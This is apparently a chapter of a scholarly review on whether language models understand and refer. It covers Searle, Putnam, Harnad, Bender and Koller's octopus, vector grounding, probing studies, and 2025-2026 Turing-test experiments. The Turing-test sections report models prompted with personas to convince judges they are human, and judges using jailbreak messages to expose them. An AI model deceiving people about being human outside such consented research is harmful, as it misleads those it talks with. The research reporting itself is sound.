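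Kim's more damaging question is what "intrinsic intentionality" refers to. It might be the brain's ability to mirror the structure of the world, its ability to monitor itself, or conscious experience. If it is the ability to mirror the world, learning systems seem to have some of it without any biology. If it is conscious experience, Searle's claim is about consciousness rather than understanding as such. Searle would probably have accepted the link with consciousness, since by 1992 he held that an unconscious state is about something only if it could in principle become conscious. But then the Chinese room's conclusion that programs don't suffice for understanding depends on their not sufficing for consciousness, and the man's ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence about that.

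Choi proposes dropping the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both brains and machines. On his account, a system has intentionality if it contains a rule of the kind he requires for knowing, such as the school method of multiplication, whether evolution, a teacher or a training run put it there. He uses this to reject Searle's third axiom wherever correct outputs can be specified, and calls his view "a competing frame rather than a refutation".

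Searle would have asked who specifies what is correct. Choi notes that 1 + 1 = 0 is right in some systems of arithmetic and wrong in others, and concludes that a rule has meaning only together with a specified domain. If people have to specify the domain, the machine's meaning depends on them, which makes it what Searle called derived. The rule does exist independently of any observer, as Choi can reply, but it doesn't determine by itself what its outputs are about, as the program with the counters and squares shows. To remove the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality, Choi would need to show that brains also depend on someone else to specify their domain, and he doesn't argue for that.

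The journalist Robert Wright goes further than Kim or Choi. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he declares the Chinese room argument dead because language models do connect words with meanings. He asks readers to imagine a graph that plots animals by deadliness and speed, where a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model places words in a similar space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright thinks a word's position in this space plays much the same role as the information in a brain that makes up someone's grasp of the word. He defines understanding as the use of information-processing structures functionally comparable to those the brain uses when people understand, and leaves experience out of the definition.

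Searle would have said that coordinates are just more symbols. Wright supplied the labels "deadly" and "fast" on the graph, and the man in the room could look up (8, 3) without learning that rattlesnakes bite. The definition also assumes functionalism, which Searle set out to refute, so it can't show that he failed. Wright's defence is that his definition gives the only version of the question that anyone can investigate. He also says, mistakenly, that Searle's 1980 article never mentioned consciousness. Searle wrote there that it might be possible to produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it" with a different chemistry.

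Wright expects the objection that a map of words relates words only to one another, not to things. He answers that developers have since connected language models to image recognition, so that a model can identify an apple through a phone's camera and suggest what to bake with it. Searle answered this kind of argument in 1980 by imagining himself inside a robot. The camera would send him more numbers, and he wouldn't know that they came from an apple. Wright can reply, as the robot's defenders did, that the understanding belongs to the whole system rather than to the man inside it.

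## The grounding problem, from robots to language models, 1990–2026

Searle asked whether a machine that converses well understands anything. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam asked a narrower question, whether the word "apple" refers to apples when such a machine types it. He described a "Turing test for reference", in which a judge exchanges messages with an unseen partner about ordinary things. If the conversation never goes wrong, the judge concludes that the partner's words refer to the same things as his own.

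Putnam argued that a machine could pass this test while referring to nothing. People have what he called language entry rules, which take them from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules, which take them from "I'll buy some apples" to the shop. His imagined machine had no eyes or limbs, so it could only turn sentences into other sentences. It could not have picked an apple out of a bowl of lemons. Two such machines wired together would go on fooling each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam compared their talk to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him.

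He anticipated the objection that the machine is indirectly linked to apples because its builders had seen them. He thought this link too weak for reference, chiefly because the machine would carry on unchanged if apples ceased to exist. Language models have a similar link to apples through the people who wrote their training text, and much of the later dispute is about whether that link is enough for reference.

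### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they stand for. Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

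Harnad asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as scholars have deciphered lost scripts by drawing on languages they knew. But a learner with no first language who looked up the character for "apple" would find only more characters, whose definitions would be made up of still more characters. Every definition could be correct without any of them connecting the character to an actual apple.

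Harnad proposed to solve the problem by connecting some of the symbols to sensory representations. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two kinds he proposed. An iconic representation is an analogue of the pattern that an object casts on the sense organs, and allows a creature to tell one thing from another. A categorical representation keeps only the features the creature needs to sort things into categories, such as apples and pears. Harnad expected neural networks to learn these features from examples. Once a system has names for enough categories, it can combine them to form other meanings. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time she saw one.

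Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's proposal only ties one internal representation to another. Linking the word "apple" to a stored image does not explain why the word is about apples, because the same question arises about the image. The link is indeed not enough by itself, but a creature that learnt its categories by handling apples and being corrected has more than that, because apples helped to cause the image and shaped how the creature uses it. Harnad's proposal was therefore better than his critics allow, though he still needed to explain why that sort of history produces meaning.

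### The Total Turing Test

Harnad thought words needed grounding, so he rejected tests conducted only in text, but he did not reject behavioural tests altogether. In papers published around 1990, he proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be able to do everything a person can do with words, objects and other people, so that nobody can tell its performance from a person's over a lifetime. If the judge puts two apples on the table and asks which is riper, the robot has to look at them and perhaps squeeze them. Turing had put his players in another room so that their looks would not count, but this also prevented the judge from seeing what they could do with their hands.

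Harnad accepted this test for the reason Turing gave in his reply about solipsism, that we have no better basis for crediting one another with minds. He did not think passing would prove that the robot had a mind, so he held the evidential claim but not the constitutive one. His caution was wise, because Block had already described a robot that would pass by looking up every movement in a table. The larger test partly answers Mays's complaint that human thinking is mixed with sensing and willing.

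Harnad also thought that his robot escaped the Chinese room. Searle had answered the robot reply by imagining himself inside the robot, receiving the camera's output as symbols. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up this input as "just more Chinese". Harnad replied that turning light into signals is a physical process, not a form of symbol manipulation. If Searle handles only the symbols that arrive from the camera, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the robot fails too. If he also does the camera's work, he sees the apple in front of the robot. This reply counters Searle's claim that he could do everything the robot does and still understand nothing, but it gives no reason to think that the robot understands.

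### Three accounts of what "apple" means

Putnam and Harnad agreed that a word needs some connection with the world to have meaning. Philosophers disagree about which connection matters, and their accounts imply different conclusions about a model that has only processed text.

On the causal account that Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1970s, a word refers to the thing its use traces back to. People once applied "apple" to a certain fruit, others picked the word up from them, and so on to the present speaker, who may know very little about apples. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he deferred to people who could. A similar chain connects apples to a language model, through growers, cooks and botanists who wrote about them. But such a chain also connects apples to a photocopier. When a photocopier reproduces a recipe,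 the word "apple" on the copy refers to apples because the cook meant it to, and nobody thinks the photocopier has referred to anything. The causal account therefore needs a way to distinguish a system that uses a word from a device that passes it on.

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan thought that a causal connection was not enough for representation, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. They turned to biological function and learning to explain what makes a representation right or wrong. A heart that stops pumping has failed, since hearts exist because pumping helped earlier animals. On Dretske's account, an inner state represents apples when, through learning, it comes to control some behaviour because it indicates apples. On Millikan's, the state represents whatever has to be the case for the creature's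 use of it to succeed in its normal way. If a child bites into a wax apple that she took for a real one, her inner state has misrepresented it on either view.

A text-only model does badly by this standard, at least before any further training. Its training rewards only correct predictions of text, so if a document says that apples grow underground, predicting "underground" counts as a success. Any function that training has given the model's "apple" states therefore seems to concern text rather than fruit.

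The third account identifies a word's meaning with its role in a network of inferences. Anyone who knows what "apple" means will infer from "this is an apple" that it is a fruit and probably has a core. Ned Block defended a version of this view in the 1980s. A language model fits the account far better than his lookup table would, because it can apply its information about apples to a situation nobody has described before.

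The inferential account leaves out what words refer to, as Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets drew the same inferences about "water", yet they were talking about different liquids. Similarly, if Twin Earth's orchards grew an unrelated fruit that nobody could tell from an apple, its writers might produce our texts word for word. A model trained on those texts would be identical to ours, so the inferences it draws could not determine which fruit its words were about.

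### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned these worries into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The form of language is what anyone can observe of it, such as marks on paper or characters in a file.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about the world.
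3. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn the relation.
5. So such a model cannot learn meaning.

They supported the fourth premise with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how each castaway will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. It manages small talk, but when the castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for advice on building one, the octopus can only say something encouraging, because it has no idea what rope or coconuts are. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, the octopus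 can't help.

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Its continuations were fluent but contained no usable advice. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals". They concluded from the results that the problem was beyond GPT-2, and argued that it was beyond any model trained on text alone.

That prediction failed within months. In one of its developers' tests in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict text, solved every two-digit addition problem after seeing some worked examples in its prompt. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Current models routinely handle both the bear question and the sum. The bear question is no longer a good test, because people have discussed it online for six years and a model may have memorised sensible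 answers, but a tester can easily substitute a goose and two umbrellas. Most current models were also trained on images or human ratings, so their success is weaker evidence than GPT-3's of what a model can learn from text alone.

The octopus learned from only two people's messages, whereas a model's training text contains millions of descriptions of what ropes hold and how levers tip. People wrote those descriptions in response to the world, and the patterns in them carry information about it. The fourth premise, as a claim about what a text-trained system will be able to say, was therefore wrong about the examples Bender and Koller chose. They could still maintain that an octopus that gives excellent advice about coconuts doesn't know what a coconut is. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. This version is harder to refute, but it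 no longer includes a failure by the octopus as evidence, and it relies on the reader's intuition much as the Chinese room does.

### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the second premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a system's internal states relate to one another, and that language models probably capture important parts of it. They also concluded that one has to examine how a model's internal states are related to tell whether it has meanings, and that nobody can determine this from its architecture, training data or training task.

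This is plausible for many words. People understand "unicorn" even though it refers to nothing. Someone who draws every correct inference with "and" has nothing more to learn about its meaning, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's representation of "and" may be as meaningful as it can be. "Uncle" might come close. But a person who could discuss apples all day and not recognise one would lack something most of us consider part of knowing the word "apple". Conceptual role therefore answers Bender and Koller's claim that a text-trained model can learn no meaning at all, but it leaves reference open, as Twin Earth shows.

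### Borrowed reference

Putnam's causal account can be used to argue against his own verdict on the machine. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who reads the single sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and texts it to a friend. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. But Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He can do this because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be referring to anyone.

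Suppose a language model is trained on the same sentence and prints it. The usual objection is that the model has never met Peano or bitten an apple, but Luke hasn't met Peano either. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of experience can't be what prevents a model's words from referring. For them, the question is whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the way Luke does.

Putnam's objection that his machine would go on talking about apples even if they vanished is weaker against this argument, because people can refer to things that no longer exist. They still refer to Peano, who died in 1932. Telling either Luke or a model that all the apples are gone can also change what they say next.

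Luke plainly has an intention that the model may lack. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Kripke himself required a speaker who borrows a name to intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such condition is plausible, provided it is weak enough for a small child to meet, since children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities. They leave open whether a model can meet even this weak condition.

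Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer to things he has never encountered. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference requires the senses. But nobody doubts that Izzy, a human being who wants to get out, has intentions, so his case does not help with the objection about intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is also only about the model's words. Whether the model itself refers to anything is a separate question, as the photocopier suggests.

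### The vector grounding problem

A language model computes with vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, rather than with symbols of the kind Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the basic difficulty remains. A vector's position depends on other vectors, so the model seems to be stuck relating numbers to other numbers, much as a dictionary defines words only with other words. They call this the vector grounding problem and think that some models can solve it.

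Their solution combines causes with function. The causal part resembles Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. Few people have ever been near enriched uranium, but what they say about it is still about uranium, because they learnt of it from others. A language model can be one more link in such a chain. For the standard of error that Dretske and Millikan wanted, they turn to the later training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback:

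1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. People rank the answers by stated norms, which usually include truthfulness.
3. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings.
4. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

If raters mark down "apples grow underground" because it is false, facts about apples have helped shape the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model has acquired the function of stating facts, and that it misrepresents the world when it states a falsehood.

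The second step is the weak point. Raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, training rewards the mistake, so one could equally say that the model's function is to write what raters approve of. Biological function raises the same problem, so it is hard to reject the argument for the model on this ground and still accept it for a frog. The frog's visual system helps it catch flies, but the frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether its inner state represents flies or small dark things.

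Some newer training doesn't rely on human raters. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. When developers train a coding agent by running the programs it writes, a program that crashes gets no reward, whatever anyone thinks of it. This strengthens the case that the model's states are about the behaviour of programs, but not the case that any of them are about apples.

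*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces this meaning to human practice, which shapes language, then the training data and finally the model's numbers. It calls any resulting reference derivative, and a sceptic may likewise call all this meaning second-hand. But, as with Dennett's robot, meaning that originates in people is not necessarily derived in Searle's sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the same distinction.

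Grounding would not amount to understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model's internal states to nerve cells in the visual cortex that represent edges without knowing anything about them. If they are right, a model's word "apple" could be about apples whether or not a reader interpreted it that way, and the model might still not understand what it had written.

### Recovering the map from the text

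Whether text carries the shape of the world is something researchers can measure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did so for geography in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world to Llama 2, a family of models trained on text alone, and recorded the internal numbers that each name produced. For some of the places, they fitted a linear formula that turned those numbers into latitude and longitude. They then used the formula to predict the locations of places it had not been fitted to. They scored the predictions by

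R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average location).

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average location every time, and 1 means they are perfect. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored about 0.91.

In a more demanding version, the researchers left out whole countries. The formula tended to get the relative positions of places within a country right but put the country as a whole in the wrong spot. This showed that much of the layout came from the model, but the researchers had supplied, through the formula, part of the link between the layout and the globe.

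Coordinates also appear all over the web, so a model could have picked up some of its geography from numbers in the text. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used a task that a model could not solve with memorised coordinates. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, Patel and Pavlick drew small grids in text characters, marked one position and showed the model a few examples labelled with words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then label new grids, including ones from a world they had rotated, but smaller models could not generalise this way. They also showed GPT-3 the red, green and blue values of some colours and asked for the values of others. It did well, which suggests that its colour words are related to each other in much the same way as the colours are.

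Coelho Mollo and Millière also report a study that compared 12 text-only language models with 14 models trained only on images. The researchers could map one kind of model's internal space onto the other's with a linear formula, and the match improved as the models got larger. The two kinds of model had therefore developed partly similar internal arrangements without sharing any training data.

These results count against the view that the system only shuffles unrelated tokens, but they don't show reference by themselves. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that it is trivially easy to find some set of things with a given structure. A street plan without names might fit two towns equally well, and it is a plan of one only because someone surveyed that town. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a causal history can establish reference as the survey does, the structure in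 the vectors adds detail to a connection that already exists.

### Cameras and robot arms

Van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" to include models that process images and tool commands, so the text-only model that these arguments assume is no longer typical. Adding images most directly addresses the complaint that a model couldn't recognise an apple, but it is less clear that images address the problem of reference.

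OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, shows why. OpenAI trained it on pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. CLIP can pick the best caption for a new photograph, so in one respect it has what Putnam's machine lacked. But its training rewarded it for matching pictures with the captions that came with them. If people had regularly captioned pictures of pears "apple", CLIP would have learnt to do the same and counted as successful. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude, surprisingly, that a text-only model trained on feedback about truth may be better grounded than CLIP. Their conclusion depends heavily on the weight they give to function. On a causal account, a photograph of an apple is linked to the fruit much more directly than a paragraph about one.

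Giving a language model a robot body does not settle the matter either. In Google's SayCan system (2022), a person might ask for an apple, and a language model would break the request into steps for the robot, such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple". The language model did not learn from whether the robot succeeded, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body did nothing to ground the model's words. But the robot's choices did depend on its surroundings, because SayCan used them to estimate how likely each step was to succeed, then used the estimate to choose among the steps the language model rated highly. Whether SayCan's "apple" is grounded therefore depends on whether the question is about the language model or the whole robot, the same issue that divided Searle from the defenders of the systems reply.

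The answer is clearer for an agent trained by Felix Hill and colleagues (2020). It explored a simulated room and received a sentence such as "This is a dax" when it looked at an unfamiliar object. The researchers then moved everything around, told it to pick up a dax, and rewarded it only if it chose the right object. The agent learnt to do this after being introduced to the name once. Its "dax" state had a causal link to the object and a function that depended on finding it, at least within the simulated room.

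Recent robots often use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Such a model has both entry rules and exit rules in Putnam's sense. But if developers train it only to copy recordings of people steering a robot, success during training still means matching the recordings, just as a language model's success means matching the text. Training it on whether it completes a task, such as putting an apple in a bowl, would bring it closer to Harnad's learner. No robot yet comes close to passing his Total Turing Test.

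Even feedback from the world may not give a system a correct grasp of what it is doing. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models improve compiled computer programs and tune the settings used to train neural networks. He calls an explanation "grounded" when the cause it states matches the measured changes, a different sense from Harnad's. In the first task, the models' changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the second, where the relevant causes were easier to observe, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the changes worked. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because there were only two tasks and the confidence interval for the combined difference runs from 33 to 91 points. But the result is a reason for caution in judging a robot by what it does with apples, since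 it might pick the ripe one every time and still be wrong about how it recognised it, as people sometimes are.

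## Language models pass the Turing test, 2025–2026

Conversing by text is much easier than passing Harnad's lifelong test with a body, and language models can now do it well enough to mislead most judges. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the real human. Jones and Bergen released their first results in March 2025 and added a longer experiment before the journal PNAS published the study in May 2026.

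Earlier tests had mostly used one partner at a time. In a 2023 online game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. According to *Who are you?* (2026), players facing a bot recognised it in only 60% of games. Such scores are hard to interpret because judges also mistake people for machines. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier study from Jones and Bergen's group, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time but recognised real humans only 71% of the time. In a three-party test, the judge can compare the two partners directly and knows that exactly one is human, so guessing will be right half the time.

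### The experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played up to eight rounds, half as the judge and half as the hidden human. The judge saw two chats side by side, started both conversations and had five minutes to decide which partner was human. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge asked each partner only about four questions.

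The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and they gave it recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they tested GPT-4o with the basic prompt, and ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s.

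The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human. The first three columns cover the 1,023 five-minute games.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
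| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games. In the longer experiment, 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games, all lasting the full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. It won 89 of 150 games. Even with the extra time, judges couldn't pick out either language model.

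### What the numbers can establish

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. By convention, a result is significant if guessing would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. This makes the criterion easier to meet in a small experiment. If a judge correctly identifies the machine in seven games out of ten, the machine still passes, because guessing would produce a score at least that high 17% of the time.

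With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won only 32 of its 76 games (42%) against Prolific participants. Because that is not significantly below 50%, GPT-4.5 passed with that group by this criterion even without the persona. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games (45%) against undergraduates, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so those judges might be right as often as 64% of the time in the long run.

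To show that judges can't tell a machine from a person, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference to ignore, and then show that any real difference is smaller. If they chose five percentage points, they would need about 385 games per system even if the judges' verdicts split exactly evenly, and no system in the study played that many.

A win rate near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and its 23% win rate shows that most judges were paying attention. But ELIZA is easy to catch, so judges who caught it could still miss subtler differences between a machine and a person. GPT-4o's 21% is a better check, because GPT-4o writes fluently and the judges still usually recognised it as the machine.

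GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is much stronger evidence than a rate near 50% would be, because careless judging would bring the rate closer to 50% and guessing would almost never produce 185 wins in 254 games. The 73% rate also means that GPT-4.5 was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. The judges noticed some difference but misread it, so reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. They never learnt after a round whether they had been right, so they could not correct themselves. Another kind of judge might read the difference correctly, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses 557 pairs of the recorded conversations to test whether language models can.

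Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never outperform people at being human, so a win rate above 50% means the experiment was flawed. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem, so a machine can match a judge's idea of a person better than most people do. Their reply is convincing, but it means the test measures how well a player fits the judge's expectations.

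### Disputes about time, motivation and prompts

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got almost the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and 36 of 37 judges identified the machine. For comparison, they ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges answered correctly.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies to their longer games, which lasted 14 minutes on average. They consider a five-minute limit a misreading of Turing. Their own data don't support this explanation, since game length did not predict whether the verdict was right. They also recommend 14 to 23 minutes for tests that compare judges' accuracy with chance, and Jones and Bergen's longer games fall within that range.

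The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to make frequent grammatical errors but also to answer in formal language, and let it choose most of its own personality. Jones and Bergen's persona used slang, and when they tested GPT-4o without a persona, judges identified it in 79% of games. The two studies are therefore compatible, because one language model can be easy to identify while a different model with better instructions fools most judges.

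Rahimov and colleagues had other complaints about the first version of Jones and Bergen's study. Participants switched between judging and being judged, which might have confused them. Nobody checked that they understood the rules or paid them more for being right. About a quarter of the verdicts in ELIZA's games were wrong, which Rahimov and colleagues take as a sign of a faulty set-up. In their own "enhanced" test, each person had one role and had to pass a short quiz. The judge and the human witness each received 50 cents, and another 50 cents if the judge was right.

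They report that a language model that passed a simpler test failed the enhanced one. Better motivation may well have helped the judges. But the simpler test lasted two minutes instead of five and had only one chat window, in which the judge always talked to a machine, so the comparison can't show how much of the judges' improvement came from the bonus or the quiz.

### A newer model, and tasks beyond conversation

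All the models in Jones and Bergen's study are now old. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested the newer ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. Thirty-six people completed the experiment, each acting as both judge and witness. Judges sent each question to a person and the model at the same time, and saw both answers together. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

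In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. This result makes it hard to argue that models pass only because judges have too little time, but it is weak evidence that judges cannot tell the model from a human. With only 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, and the study did not include a simple chatbot such as ELIZA to check whether they could detect a weaker system. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge may have helped it.

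Other tests have been harder for the models. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into mixed group discussions where each participant judged the others. Participants only sometimes mistook a model for a human.

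*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), by Mengmi Zhang, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues, compared people with AI systems on three language tasks (captioning pictures, associating words and conversing) and three visual ones (listing the objects in a picture, naming its main colour and moving the eyes around it). In the study's first version, 549 people and 26 AI systems supplied the responses, and 1,126 human judges and 10 computer programs took part in 25,650 tests. The machines often passed for people in both language and vision. But simple programs trained to tell the two apart did better than the human judges, so the machines' behaviour still differed from people's in ways the human judges had missed.

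### What the judges relied on

Jones and Bergen classified each game by what the judge did, and a game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as a typo (27%), followed by how the conversation flowed (23%), though many could give only a gut feeling.

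Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, though these were not the most common approaches. Strategies were not randomly assigned, so the judges who used these may have been more skilful. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, perhaps because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

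Judges in Finland did worse than guessing when they relied on style. They cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 of 178 question-by-question assessments, and were right in two of those and wrong in 15. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, while the other said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge decided the second player was the human, citing a missing comma and a casual verb form, but it was the model.

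Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test may measure humanlikeness rather than intelligence. More exactly, it measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a person rather than a machine. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew.

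The persona's effect supports this conclusion. Suppose a model advises, "They'll rot if you put them in now. Wait for the soil to dry," when asked about the beans. With the persona it might write "nah theyll rot lol, wait til its dry". The second version sounds more like a person typing on a phone, but it shows no better grasp of soil or seeds. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but a few lines about slang and shyness are very unlikely to have doubled its understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it could discuss far more subjects. A win rate that depends so heavily on style, whether high or low, is poor evidence of understanding.

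Jones and Bergen dispute that the models won through superficial tricks. They argue that a model might lose for a superficial reason, but to win it has to seem more human than at least half the people it competes with. They are right that slang alone would not be enough, since the model also has to give relevant answers to questions it has not received in advance. But relevant answers to about four questions, mostly small talk, are a much lower standard than Turing's exchange about the summer's day, in which each answer had to meet a new objection. Temtsin and colleagues also compare the persona in an earlier study by Jones and Bergen with Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges may have excused Goostman's poor answers because of the character's age.

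Kabbach argued that models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass a test of average human intelligence because they are designed to be exceptionally intelligent. The results without a persona fit that argument well, but the results with one show that instructions can make a model seem ordinary enough to pass, even if its developers trained it to be exceptionally helpful and well informed.

Rapaport draws a different lesson. He compares the judge to one on a television cooking competition, whose verdict depends on personal taste as well as on the food, so a chef who loses isn't necessarily a bad one. He thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent, since they already treat its answers like a knowledgeable person's, often without checking them. This is a good reason to study how people respond to language models, but it doesn't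 tell us whether a model understands, because changing a few lines of its prompt can reverse the judge's verdict.

### Who wrote the character?

Jones and Bergen argue that the models still passed despite using a persona, because every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This defence is reasonable, but the persona still matters for spontaneity because the introversion, slang and interest in internet culture did not originate with the model. The researchers had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand, and chose this persona because it worked best. Bergen thinks models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires.

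The Finnish test casts some doubt on Bergen's assessment. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. It invented a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions, and it specified that the aim was to seem credible, not intelligent. The model may have worked this out from what it had learnt about people, or drawn on published accounts of earlier Turing tests, which describe similar characters. Either way, the researchers set the goal and asked for the prompt.

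Even if people wrote the character, they did not write its replies. The persona prompt includes an instruction to use slang, but not what to say when a judge asks about the model's weekend. An actor who improvises in a part someone else devised is still the author of his lines. The researchers also instructed the human players to convince the judge that they were human.

The experiment gives little evidence about stimulus-free speech. The judge opened every conversation and players could send only one message at a time, so almost everything a model wrote was a reply. A reply could still include an unprompted remark, like the neighbour's about her grandmother and the moon. But if a model had been instructed to seem human, a judge could not tell whether such a remark was spontaneous or an attempt to follow that instruction.

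## What evidence from inside the models adds, 2022–2026

Judges in a Turing test see only words, and GPT-4.5's success in passing as human depended heavily on a few lines in its prompt telling it to use slang and act shy. Researchers can also record the numbers a model computes while producing a reply, change some of them and see whether the reply changes.

### How much a pass is worth

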